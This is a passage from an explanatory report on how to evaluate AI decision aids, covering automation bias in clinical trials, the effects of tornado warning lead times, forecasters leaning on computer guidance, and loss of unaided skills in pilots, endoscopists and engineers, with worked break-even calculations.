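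Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100 per cent presumably means that they rated the wrong patients higher. Morey and colleagues report that participants mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, in routine cases that people without AI handled easily. The notes, which could have alerted them, made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed everything else on the screen.

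The losses were larger than the gains, but bad predictions might be much rarer. Suppose every prediction were either one of the best or one of the worst. If we use the midpoint of each range, the AI would lower average performance only if more than about 36 per cent of its predictions were among the worst. An AI that was badly wrong for 5 per cent of patients would clearly raise the average but still lead nurses to overlook emergencies they would have recognised alone. Morey and colleagues therefore want testers to report strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately. They are right, but a hospital also needs to know how common each is before it can decide whether to deploy the AI.

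The analysis also suggests that the participants weren't being lazy. They did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, so asking them to try harder would not have helped much. But most of them were undergraduates. Experienced intensive-care nurses might trust their own judgement more, and the study included only twelve licensed nurses, which is too few to tell.

Doctors with training in AI can also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians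 did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each. The trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. It also doesn't measure the share of errors doctors would miss in normal use, where GPT-4o would not be wrong about half the patients. It does show that doctors can miss AI errors even after a course on evaluating AI output.

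An assessor who doesn't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong can mistake compliance for good judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's two most likely answers to hard questions got 38.3 per cent right, up from 28.4 per cent without help. The AI alone got 37.7 per cent. People and the AI together seem to have done better than either alone, but mainly because people adopted the AI's correct suggestions. A hospital that wanted people to catch the AI's mistakes would have learned almost nothing from the overall score about how well they did so.

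Reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each checked 12 debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Those with the AI were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and took 26 per cent less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and were one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements.

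Vaccaro and colleagues usually found the opposite when the AI outperformed people working alone, although the pair's small lead over the AI in this study was not statistically significant. The form of the advice may explain the difference. The case files averaged 55 pages, and each recommendation quoted the passage or table it depended on and linked to the page. Checking a quoted date takes much less effort than finding it. The nurses saw a percentage, which they could check only by assessing the patient again.

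The court study also had few errors and defects to count for each requirement. The AI made roughly 100 errors across the seven requirements, but only about 4 to 27 on any one of them. Of 18 cases in which the creditor asked for more than the original complaint allowed, unaided students caught 11 and aided students caught 17. Of 19 defects in debtors' addresses, aided students caught one fewer than unaided students. Two requirements had no defects, so the study could not show whether the AI helped students find real problems there.

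### Why people behave differently in a trial

Participants who know that someone is scoring them tend to check the AI's work more. This affects both groups, but it may hide more of the problem with B, because people are more likely to stop checking when they use B. A short trial also understates the problem. The law students used their AI for only part of a single four-hour session, which was too short for them to get bored of checking answers that turned out to be right. They also had 10 minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend about four.

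Including too many errors in the trial distorts the results in two ways. People who notice the errors become wary, which makes the uncaught share lower than it would be at work. The average score also makes the AI look more harmful than it is, because the trial contains far more wrong advice than real work does. An assessor can correct the average by putting the trial's uncaught share and override rate into the hospital's formula with the AI's real error rate, but no formula can correct for the wariness.

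Weak incentives have the opposite effect. The law students received a $100 gift card and a free dinner however well they did, and no debtor lost wages if a student missed a defect. Someone with a real patient or a professional licence at stake might check more carefully. People working without the AI may also try less hard in a trial, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

With the hospital's own radiologists, the trial's distortions would probably make B look better on balance, because the radiologists would take some professional pride in the result and know that colleagues would see it. If B's uncaught share is above 60 per cent in a short, closely watched trial, the hospital has good reason to expect at least as bad a result in daily use. A share of 50 per cent is a much less reliable guide, since it could rise above 60 once the scoring stops. The court's researchers plan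 to follow their assistant for a year at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, and a hospital with a borderline result would also need to keep measuring after release.

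## Judging what longer warning times will make people do

An AI update that gives earlier warnings is harder to judge than one that leaves people's options unchanged, because people can do things with an hour's notice that they can't do with fifteen minutes. A radiologist chooses between the same actions whichever version of an AI tool she uses, so a trial can compare the versions directly. *Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Even an accurate warning can lead someone to do something more dangerous than they would have done with less lead time.

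Extra warning time can't hurt if people choose well, the early warning is as reliable as the late one, and one person's choice doesn't interfere with another's. Under those conditions, anyone who hears an hour ahead can wait 45 minutes and then do whatever they would have done with a 15-minute warning. All three conditions can fail for a tornado warning.

Suppose a tornado hits a town of 1,000 people, where the chance of dying is 0.2 per cent for people who take shelter, 2 per cent for people who wait at home without sheltering, and 5 per cent for drivers caught on the road. Drivers who get clear in time are as safe as people who take shelter. With 15 minutes' warning, the few people who drive away leave too late and get caught.

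| | 15 minutes | 60 minutes, clear roads | 60 minutes, jammed roads | 60 minutes, clear roads, after many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | 750 | 550 | 550 | 350 |
| Wait | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Drive away | 50 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Expected deaths | 8.0 | 5.6 | 17.6 | 9.2 |

The longer warning saves lives if the roads stay clear and more than doubles the deaths if they jam. With these choices, it leads to fewer deaths than the shorter one only if a driver's chance of dying is below about 1.2 per cent. Each driver may have made a sensible decision, since the road would have been clear if the other 249 had stayed at home.

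The last column shows the effect of less reliable warnings. Suppose half of the 15-minute warnings and four in five of the 60-minute warnings are false alarms. For every real tornado, the town then gets one false alarm with the short warning and four with the long one. If 200 people wait instead of sheltering because of the false alarms, the longer warning leads to more deaths than the shorter one, even when the roads are clear. The longer warning's false alarms also cause about 1,000 needless drives for every real tornado, compared with 50 for the shorter warning.

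### Deaths by length of warning

Americans currently get about 15 minutes' warning of a tornado (Lynch, 2026, *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds*). Forecasters mostly wait to issue a warning until they detect signs of a tornado. Warn-on-Forecast, a computer model that predicts how individual storms will develop, could let them warn people sooner. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) says the model could give up to two hours' warning and that the National Weather Service began demonstrating it in 2025.

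*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) compares warnings with casualties for US tornadoes between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but at longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning. This increase in deaths depends on five deadly tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter call the result "not robust".

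A few tornadoes can distort such figures. *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, Simmons's slides for a talk, counts 50,445 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007, of which 228 caused two-thirds of the deaths. The most dangerous storms also tend to get the longest warnings. Simmons told Live Science that this is almost inevitable, since the largest storms last longest and are the easiest to detect (*Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*). Long warnings can therefore seem to cause deaths that are really due to the severity of the storms. The researchers adjusted for the tornado's strength, path length and time of day, among other things, but a strength scale with only six levels can't capture everything that makes one storm worse than another. They also didn't know how the victims had died, so they couldn't tell whether the extra time had led anyone into danger.

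The later book by Simmons and Sutter, in an extract quoted by TraderPlanet, makes the weaker claim that casualties stop falling when warnings exceed 15 minutes, not that they rise. That seems the safer reading, and it suggests that improving the shortest warnings would help more than stretching the average to an hour. Between 2000 and 2004, 45.5 per cent of tornadoes came with five minutes' warning or less. Simmons estimated that giving people 6 to 15 minutes' warning of those tornadoes would cut total tornado deaths by 21 per cent and injuries by 15 per cent.

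False alarms matter about as much as lead time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, also by Simmons and Sutter, found that tornadoes kill more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Warning earlier by accepting more false alarms could therefore cause as many deaths as it prevents.

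The National Weather Service's targets don't measure whether earlier tornado warnings help. In 2017 Congress set a goal of predicting tornadoes more than an hour ahead to reduce deaths and economic losses. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found official targets for lead time (at least 13 minutes), detection and false alarms, but no official measure of lives or money saved. The agency also hadn't assessed how well its communication about tornado risk worked.

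Even the lead-time figure can improve without anyone being warned sooner. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which carried out the evaluation, points out that the reported figure rises when a tornado lasts longer. The agency calculates a lead time for each minute the tornado lasts and averages them. If forecasters issue a warning 10 minutes before a tornado touches down and keep it in force, the first people in its path get 10 minutes of warning however long it lasts. But the average lead time is about 15 minutes for a tornado that lasts 10 minutes and about 30 for one that lasts 40.

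### What people say they would do with an hour

Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues (2011), in *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*, surveyed 320 visitors to the National Weather Center in Norman, Oklahoma. On average, the visitors wanted 34.3 minutes' warning, much more than the 13 minutes typical at the time but well short of an hour. With an hour's notice, they said they would give less priority to taking shelter, slightly more said they would flee, and most said the situation would feel less life-threatening.

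*A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast*, an earlier report on the survey by Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues, covers 136 people. They described in their own words what they would do with 15 minutes of warning and with an hour. With the longer warning, the share who mentioned taking shelter fell from 73.5 to 52.9 per cent. The share who would flee rose from 6.6 to 24.3 per cent, and the share who would look for more information rose from 11 to 43.4 per cent.

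These answers are a weak basis for predicting deaths. Someone who wrote "turn on the television" may have meant to shelter later, and about 16 per cent of people left these questions blank. Visitors to a weather centre probably know more about tornadoes than most people. In the larger survey, fleeing was "slightly more popular" with longer warnings, which suggests a smaller shift than the fourfold rise in the early figures. The answers are still useful for planning longer warnings, because they identify driving away as a response that planners need to examine.

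Newer interviews suggest that people may respond sensibly to a two-hour forecast. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *Southeastern U.S. Residents’ Perceptions and Responses to Evolving Probabilistic Tornado Forecasts*, showed 36 people a map of tornado probabilities two hours ahead, followed by a warning closer to the time. Many treated the map like a tornado watch, an alert that tornadoes are possible. They said they wouldn't worry yet but would follow later forecasts, and they took the risk more seriously when the warning came. If people behave this way in a real storm, the early forecast gives them time to prepare without replacing the later instruction to shelter. But these were answers given in an interview, and people may act differently when a tornado is approaching and they see their neighbours preparing to leave.

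### The roads out of Oklahoma City

On 31 May 2013 a tornado 4.2 kilometres wide, the widest on record, formed near El Reno, Oklahoma, and moved towards Oklahoma City. Eleven days earlier, a tornado had killed 24 people in nearby Moore. Broadcasters now told residents to get underground or drive south, and thousands of vehicles were trapped on the highways.

Hatzis and Klockow-McClain (2022) used hourly traffic counts to study the tornado evacuation in the Oklahoma City area on 31 May 2013. At 14 of the city's 33 counting stations, the main direction of traffic switched abruptly during a tornado warning. No other day between 2011 and 2018 had nearly as many of these reversals in any of the six metropolitan areas studied. After most warnings, traffic fell, probably because people got off the road. The counts can't show how many people fled, and the reversals began in the north and east of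 the city although the storms came from the west, so some drivers may have had other reasons to travel.

The tornado broke up before it reached the city, and no evacuees died. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain cite a projection that a similar tornado could have killed 225 drivers if it had hit the traffic, assuming that half the drivers in the most violent part of its path died. They also report that even when one of the strongest tornadoes destroys a permanent house, only 1 to 2 per cent of the people inside die, whereas a violent tornado has an 18 to 31 per cent chance of lifting a car off the ground. The car figure doesn't measure deaths, so the two risks can't be compared directly, but they show why the usual advice is to stay inside a sturdy building.

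The evacuation during the El Reno tornado is only indirect evidence against longer warnings, though it is often used that way. The National Weather Service's *May 2013 Oklahoma Tornadoes and Flash Flooding* (2014) reports that the local office's tornado warnings from 19 to 31 May had an average lead time of nearly 21 minutes, not an hour. People interviewed for the report attributed the evacuation to fear left over from the Moore tornado, a Friday rush hour, and trusted broadcasters whose advice contradicted the usual plan. Many said they were ashamed of having driven. All eight people killed by the tornado were in vehicles, but four of them were involved in storm chasing, so their deaths are weak evidence of the risk to families leaving the city.

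El Reno does show that the jammed-roads column in the example is plausible. If many more people have time to consider leaving, a city could reach the same gridlock without the unusual advice. UCAR's *A terrible tornado* reports that several hours before the storms, the local weather office discouraged people from fleeing by car but told those determined to go to leave well before a storm approached. An early warning helps those people only if they leave early. Someone with an hour's notice who watches television for 40 minutes and then drives away may be worse off than someone with 15 minutes' notice who goes straight to an inner room.

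More notice also doesn't help people who never register the warning. Flash flooding killed more people that day than the tornadoes did. The Weather Service's flood warnings in that period had an average lead time of 84 minutes, but its assessment found the public "largely unaware of the threat".

### People who need more than fifteen minutes

Fifteen minutes' warning of a tornado is too short for some people. A hospital has to move its patients. People in mobile homes are advised to leave for a sturdier building, and extra time makes the trip safer. In Simmons's figures, 43 per cent of tornado deaths occurred in mobile homes, which made up only 7.6 per cent of US housing units in 2000.

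The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *The Tornado That Didn't Surprise* (2025) describes how people responded to early notice of a tornado in Carter County, Missouri, on the night of 14 March 2025. Warn-on-Forecast predicted strongly rotating storms over the county, and forecasters telephoned local emergency officials at 7:40 pm, more than two hours before the tornado entered the county at 9:51. The emergency manager spread the news and sounded the sirens before any official warning. The number of people checked into a public shelter in Van Buren rose from 4 to 125 well before the tornado arrived. The manager, who knew them personally, thought many would have stayed in their vulnerable homes without such early notice.

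This is one success, reported by the laboratory that developed the system, and nobody can know how many of the 121 extra people would otherwise have died. It is still better evidence than a survey, because it records what people did. The early message also went first to officials who knew of an open shelter nearby, whereas people in Oklahoma City who heard "go south" had no particular place to go.

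Better warnings have clearly helped overall. Simmons estimated that expected tornado deaths fell by 30 per cent and injuries by 44 per cent after the Weather Service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s, and that the best-timed warnings halve deaths compared with no warning. According to a review, *The Tornado Warning Process*, the US death rate from tornadoes fell by 93 per cent between 1925 and 2000. Other changes, such as sturdier buildings and better medical care, may account for part of that longer decline, but they are less likely to explain the radar estimate because offices installed the equipment at different times. An assessor who rejected every improvement in warnings for fear of traffic jams would have rejected the radar despite its benefits.

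### An earlier alert for sepsis

Hospitals face a similar choice with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save a life, but a very early alert may come before there is any evidence of infection. The doctor then has to choose between giving antibiotics immediately, ordering tests, and checking the patient again in an hour or two.

Suppose 60 of every 100 patients the current software flags have an infection. A new version flags patients six hours sooner, but only 30 of every 100 are infected. If doctors give antibiotics after every alert, the number of patients treated needlessly rises from 40 to 70 per 100 alerts. If they instead order tests and return in two hours, they avoid treating many of the uninfected patients and still treat the infected ones four hours sooner than before. The new version could therefore be a clear improvement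 on a ward where doctors test first but do more harm than good where they treat after every alert.

Its prediction score would be the same on both wards. To compare them, the hospital has to record whether doctors examine the patient after each alert, which tests they order, and when they start antibiotics. It also has to find out how many of the treated patients had no infection, which is difficult. If a patient gets antibiotics at once and recovers, the doctors may never learn whether there was an infection, and the hospital could easily count the recovery as a success for the alert. A trial that assigns some wards to the new version and others to the old would at least let the hospital compare deaths and total antibiotic use.

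### When forecasters lean on the forecast

The forecasters who issue warnings also rely on computers. Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division in the Weather Service's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that this was making them passive. He observed that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called the gradual spread of this habit "meteorological cancer".

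Snellman blamed incentives as well as the technology. Forecasters who departed from the computer's forecast were usually criticised when they were wrong and seldom praised when they were right. Accepting the computer's forecast was therefore safer for them, even when a different one would have been better for the public.

His evidence of decline was thin, as he partly admitted. The quality of Chicago's forecasts had declined slightly over six years and then recovered, which could have had many causes. In the Western Region, the gap between forecasters and the computer had been closing, but the computer's forecasts were improving, so this could have happened even if forecasters were trying as hard as ever. The hospital's agreement rate can mislead for the same reason.

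His remedy provides stronger evidence. From December 1975, the region scored each office on how much its rain forecasts improved on the computer's, and sent every office a weekly ranking. That winter the forecasters produced the region's best rain forecasts to date, and they beat the computer by a record margin in the later parts of the forecast period. They evidently had skill they hadn't been using. But one winter of competition can't show whether the effort would last, and the computer's rain forecasts in the western states left a lot of room for improvement. Where guidance is now much better, a forecaster may be right to accept most of it.

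Snellman also found that the official scoring could hide the forecasters' contribution. At 16 airports, they correctly predicted 28 per cent of the occasions when cloud fell below 1,000 feet, compared with 11 per cent for the computer. The standard score rated the two about equal, so a manager who relied on it could have concluded that the forecasters added nothing, even though they were better at predicting the low cloud that pilots need to know about.

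The University of Oklahoma (2025) describes WoFSCast, an AI system developed to emulate Warn-on-Forecast. Snellman's comparison would suit it well. Researchers could score the AI's forecast and the forecaster's final version separately to see whether the forecaster's changes help, especially in dangerous weather. Snellman also doubted that people who merely accepted guidance on ordinary days would perform well in a crisis, since they would be like athletes who never practised.

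Carter County is a poor guide to how forecasters will use such a system routinely. The forecasters there already suspected that long-lived tornadoes were possible, and the model gave them the confidence to call. Scientists who had helped design the model were also advising them in an online chat as the storms developed. The Weather Service has 122 local offices, and most are unlikely to have a designer on hand every stormy night. An evaluation of wider use should include the nights when the model gave a strong signal and no tornado came. It should record whether forecasters made the calls on those nights and how many people left home because of them.

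## Checking whether people can still do the work unaided

A trial of version B measures how well radiologists read scans with its help. The hospital also needs to know how well they would read scans if the network failed, and whether they could still recognise a wrong answer from B after several years of using it.

Unaided work can get worse for three reasons. An experienced radiologist may lose a skill, which practice can restore. A younger colleague who trained with the AI may never have learned it, and needs teaching from the beginning. Or both may still read scans well when they concentrate, but try less hard when the AI is off because they are used to having help, in which case they may only need a reason to try.

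Any of these makes an outage more dangerous. To catch the AI's errors while it is running, the radiologist needs the skill itself, since checking carefully won't help if she can't recognise an early tumour. Trying less hard when the AI is off does harm only during outages and in rooms that don't have the AI.

### Giving up sooner after help from AI

People can get used to help within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for the answers, but lost access to it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group solved 57 per cent of those three problems and skipped 20 per cent. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

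That comparison exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, screened everyone on unaided problems first. The gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71 per cent for the AI group and 77 per cent for the group without it. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of problems and the other group 7 per cent, a difference that could have been chance.

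People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves, so they may have been in better practice. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. A radiologist has much more reason to persist, but an assessor should still consider lack of effort before concluding that someone has lost a skill.

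### Learning less while producing more

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial for Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?* The engineers with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the assistant didn't make them significantly faster, and that those who delegated the work to it scored lowest.

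These engineers learned less from the task than their colleagues did, but they hadn't lost a skill. A quiz after a single task can't show whether they would have caught up with more practice.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar harm in a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Tsipursky (2026) describes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in mathematics practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. Other students practised with a guided tutor, which encouraged them to work on a problem instead of giving them the solution. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected both groups to do much better in the exam.

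AI can also teach people lasting skills. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI suggested replies during live conversations. When the AI went down, agents who had worked with it kept some of their productivity gains. Perhaps they learned from seeing how customers reacted to each reply, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Neither study tested that explanation.

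The evidence is more limited for doctors in training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients in which AI helped these doctors find more precancerous growths. The trials do not establish whether the doctors become better at working without the AI, which the review calls the priority question for future research.

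### What accountants and pilots forgot

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system that didn't involve AI for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that by the time the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of lost skill than any of the short experiments. The system also never came back, and planners can easily overlook that kind of outage.

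Some skills last much longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls reasonably well without automation, although only two ever practised with the autopilot and related aids all switched off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next.

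When pilots flew by hand along a route programmed into the computer, they strayed from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes on arrival, by about 730 feet on average. When they had to navigate without the computer, they strayed from 5 of 32, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate with the older radio equipment, but none still practised it.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Pilots had more trouble recognising these failures than controlling the plane. AI errors often come without a warning too, so recognising them is the skill that matters most to the hospital. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep these skills better if they stay engaged while supervising the automation.

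The pilots had no scores from before they used automation, so nobody can say how much skill they had lost. But the results match an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated.

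### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

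| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (interval 11 to 47).

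This was a short observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could happen by chance if those centres had just had an unusually good few months.

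The bottom row of the table is another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with the AI on than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else, such as the workload, probably lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

Even if the AI caused the fall, three months seems too short for people with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues make much the same argument when they dismiss other changes over time, saying that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. They attribute the fall to doctors becoming less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be a lapse of effort, which might be reversed just as quickly.

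A trial in Norway supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rates for less experienced doctors were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but after adjustment there was no sign that they had gained or lost unaided skill.

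Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may be temporary. But the trial doesn't rule out harm, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The AI also hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

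In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) equipped half of one centre's examination rooms with AI and followed detection for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* reports that detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI. Together, these studies make the Polish figure a reasonable pessimistic assumption but a poor prediction for most hospitals.

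### How many days without the tool would cancel its benefit

Suppose a clinic does 10 colonoscopies on each of 250 working days a year. With the tool running, doctors find adenomas in more patients than they did before they had it. On days when the tool is down, they find fewer than they used to. The two effects cancel when

*share of days without the tool = gain on aided days ÷ (gain on aided days + fall on unaided days)*

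The Polish figures give an estimate of the fall in unaided detection but not of the gain from using AI, because detection with the AI was lower than before it was introduced. A larger study, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, gives a better estimate of the gain. The US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose which of its hospitals received an AI tool. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals with the tool and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, so the estimated gain was 4.9 percentage points.

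With a gain of 4.9 points and a fall of 6.0, patients would be worse off overall only if the tool were down for more than 45 per cent of days (4.9 ÷ 10.9), or about 112 of the clinic's 250. If it were down for five days, the clinic would miss adenomas in three patients whom its doctors would once have diagnosed, but would find them in about 120 others on the remaining days.

The answer depends on both estimates:

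| Gain on aided days | Fall on unaided days | Break-even days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 points | 1.6 points (low end of the Polish interval) | 188 |
| 4.9 points | 6.0 points | 112 |
| 4.9 points | 10.5 points (high end of the interval) | 80 |
| 8.0 points | 6.0 points | 143 |
| 2.0 points | 6.0 points | 63 |
| None | Any | 0 |

Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that, across 44 randomized trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when using AI and 36.7 per cent without it, a gain of 8.0 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it may already have come to depend on it. If that dependence had lowered the unaided rate by 6.0 points, the true gain would be only 2.0 points. Zhou is cautious about this suspicion because it depends on whether the doctors in each trial had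 used AI before.

*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomized trial with highly experienced doctors, found that AI didn't improve adenoma detection. Zhou's hospital stopped using a tool after a three-month trial also showed no improvement. If a clinic's doctors gain nothing from a tool, even one day of worse unaided work leaves the clinic worse off than if it had never used the tool. It therefore matters more to the clinic whether the tool helps its own doctors than exactly how long the tool's outages last.

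These figures assume that the Polish fall is real, that AI caused it, and that it carries over to American hospitals with much higher detection rates. If detection there fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, the break-even would drop to about 78 days. The calculation also assumes that the clinic examines everyone on outage days instead of postponing examinations, and that all adenomas are equally important. Many of the additional growths found with AI are tiny, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and no randomized trial has yet shown that using AI prevents cancer. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

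A clinic could easily exceed 112 days without the tool by buying it for only half its rooms, whereas a server failure won't last that long. The Polish centres did 47 per cent of examinations without the AI after introducing it, slightly above the break-even of 45 per cent. A clinic that fears a fall in unaided detection should therefore worry more about doctors moving between rooms with and without the tool than about occasional outages.

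### A check with the AI switched off

The hospital can test its radiologists without the AI on old scans with known outcomes, giving them as much time per scan as they would have during an outage. The assessor should record how much disease they miss, how many false alarms they raise and how many scans they leave unread. Unread scans matter because a radiologist who is as accurate as ever but takes twice as long would get through only half the queue.

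Without a baseline from before the AI arrived, a low score could mean that a radiologist was never very good at the task. The hospital has used version A for years, so it can no longer get that baseline for most of its staff. It can still test everyone before B arrives, and test new radiologists before they first use either version. Later rounds of testing need different scans of similar difficulty, since people may remember the old ones.

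The hospital can't learn much from a few dozen scans. By the sample-size formula used for the trial of B, it needs about 82 diseased scans per round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of disease found from 80 to 60 per cent, and more if each radiologist reads several of them. Ten radiologists could share that work, but the result would measure the department's performance, not any individual's. Live detection rates are even less sensitive. It would take about 824 colonoscopies in each period to detect a fall as large as the Polish one with the same reliability.

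The assessor can tell lost skill from low effort by comparing a person's test results with her ordinary work when the AI is off. If she does well on the test, where she knows the score counts, but badly in ordinary work, she still has the skill. Snellman's forecasters showed they still had theirs once their region ranked them. If she does badly in both, she needs practice or teaching.

The test should also cover the thinking that fades fastest. Doctors who work from AI summaries should start from the full record and decide what matters in it. Software engineers should find a fault in unfamiliar code without an assistant. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes that trainees take periodic "AI-off" assessments and form their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The idea comes partly from aviation, where the US regulator expects pilots to keep up their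 manual flying. Nobody has tested the proposal in surgery, though the guided tutor in Bastani's trial gives some reason to think that making people work first helps.

How often to repeat this is partly guesswork. The four-month decline that Mengelkoch and colleagues found suggests that once a year is too seldom for diagnosis, and a session every three months would be a cautious start. If the tool works, doctors who practise without it on real patients will miss some problems they would have found with it. In the colonoscopy example, one unaided day a month would mean missing adenomas in about 13 patients a year. Practising on recorded examinations and old scans avoids this harm, although doctors can't practise handling the instrument on a recording.

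The hospital also needs to choose a specific fallback for each task in advance. Routine scans might wait until the next day, while urgent ones go to a particular colleague who has recently passed the unaided test. Keeping version A installed helps if B breaks, but not if both run on the server that has failed. The hospital should rehearse the plan at least once on a busy day, because a single radiologist may be unable to handle all the urgent scans if there are 40 of them.

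### When a skill can be allowed to fade

Some skills aren't worth the trouble of checking. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health-system executive who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

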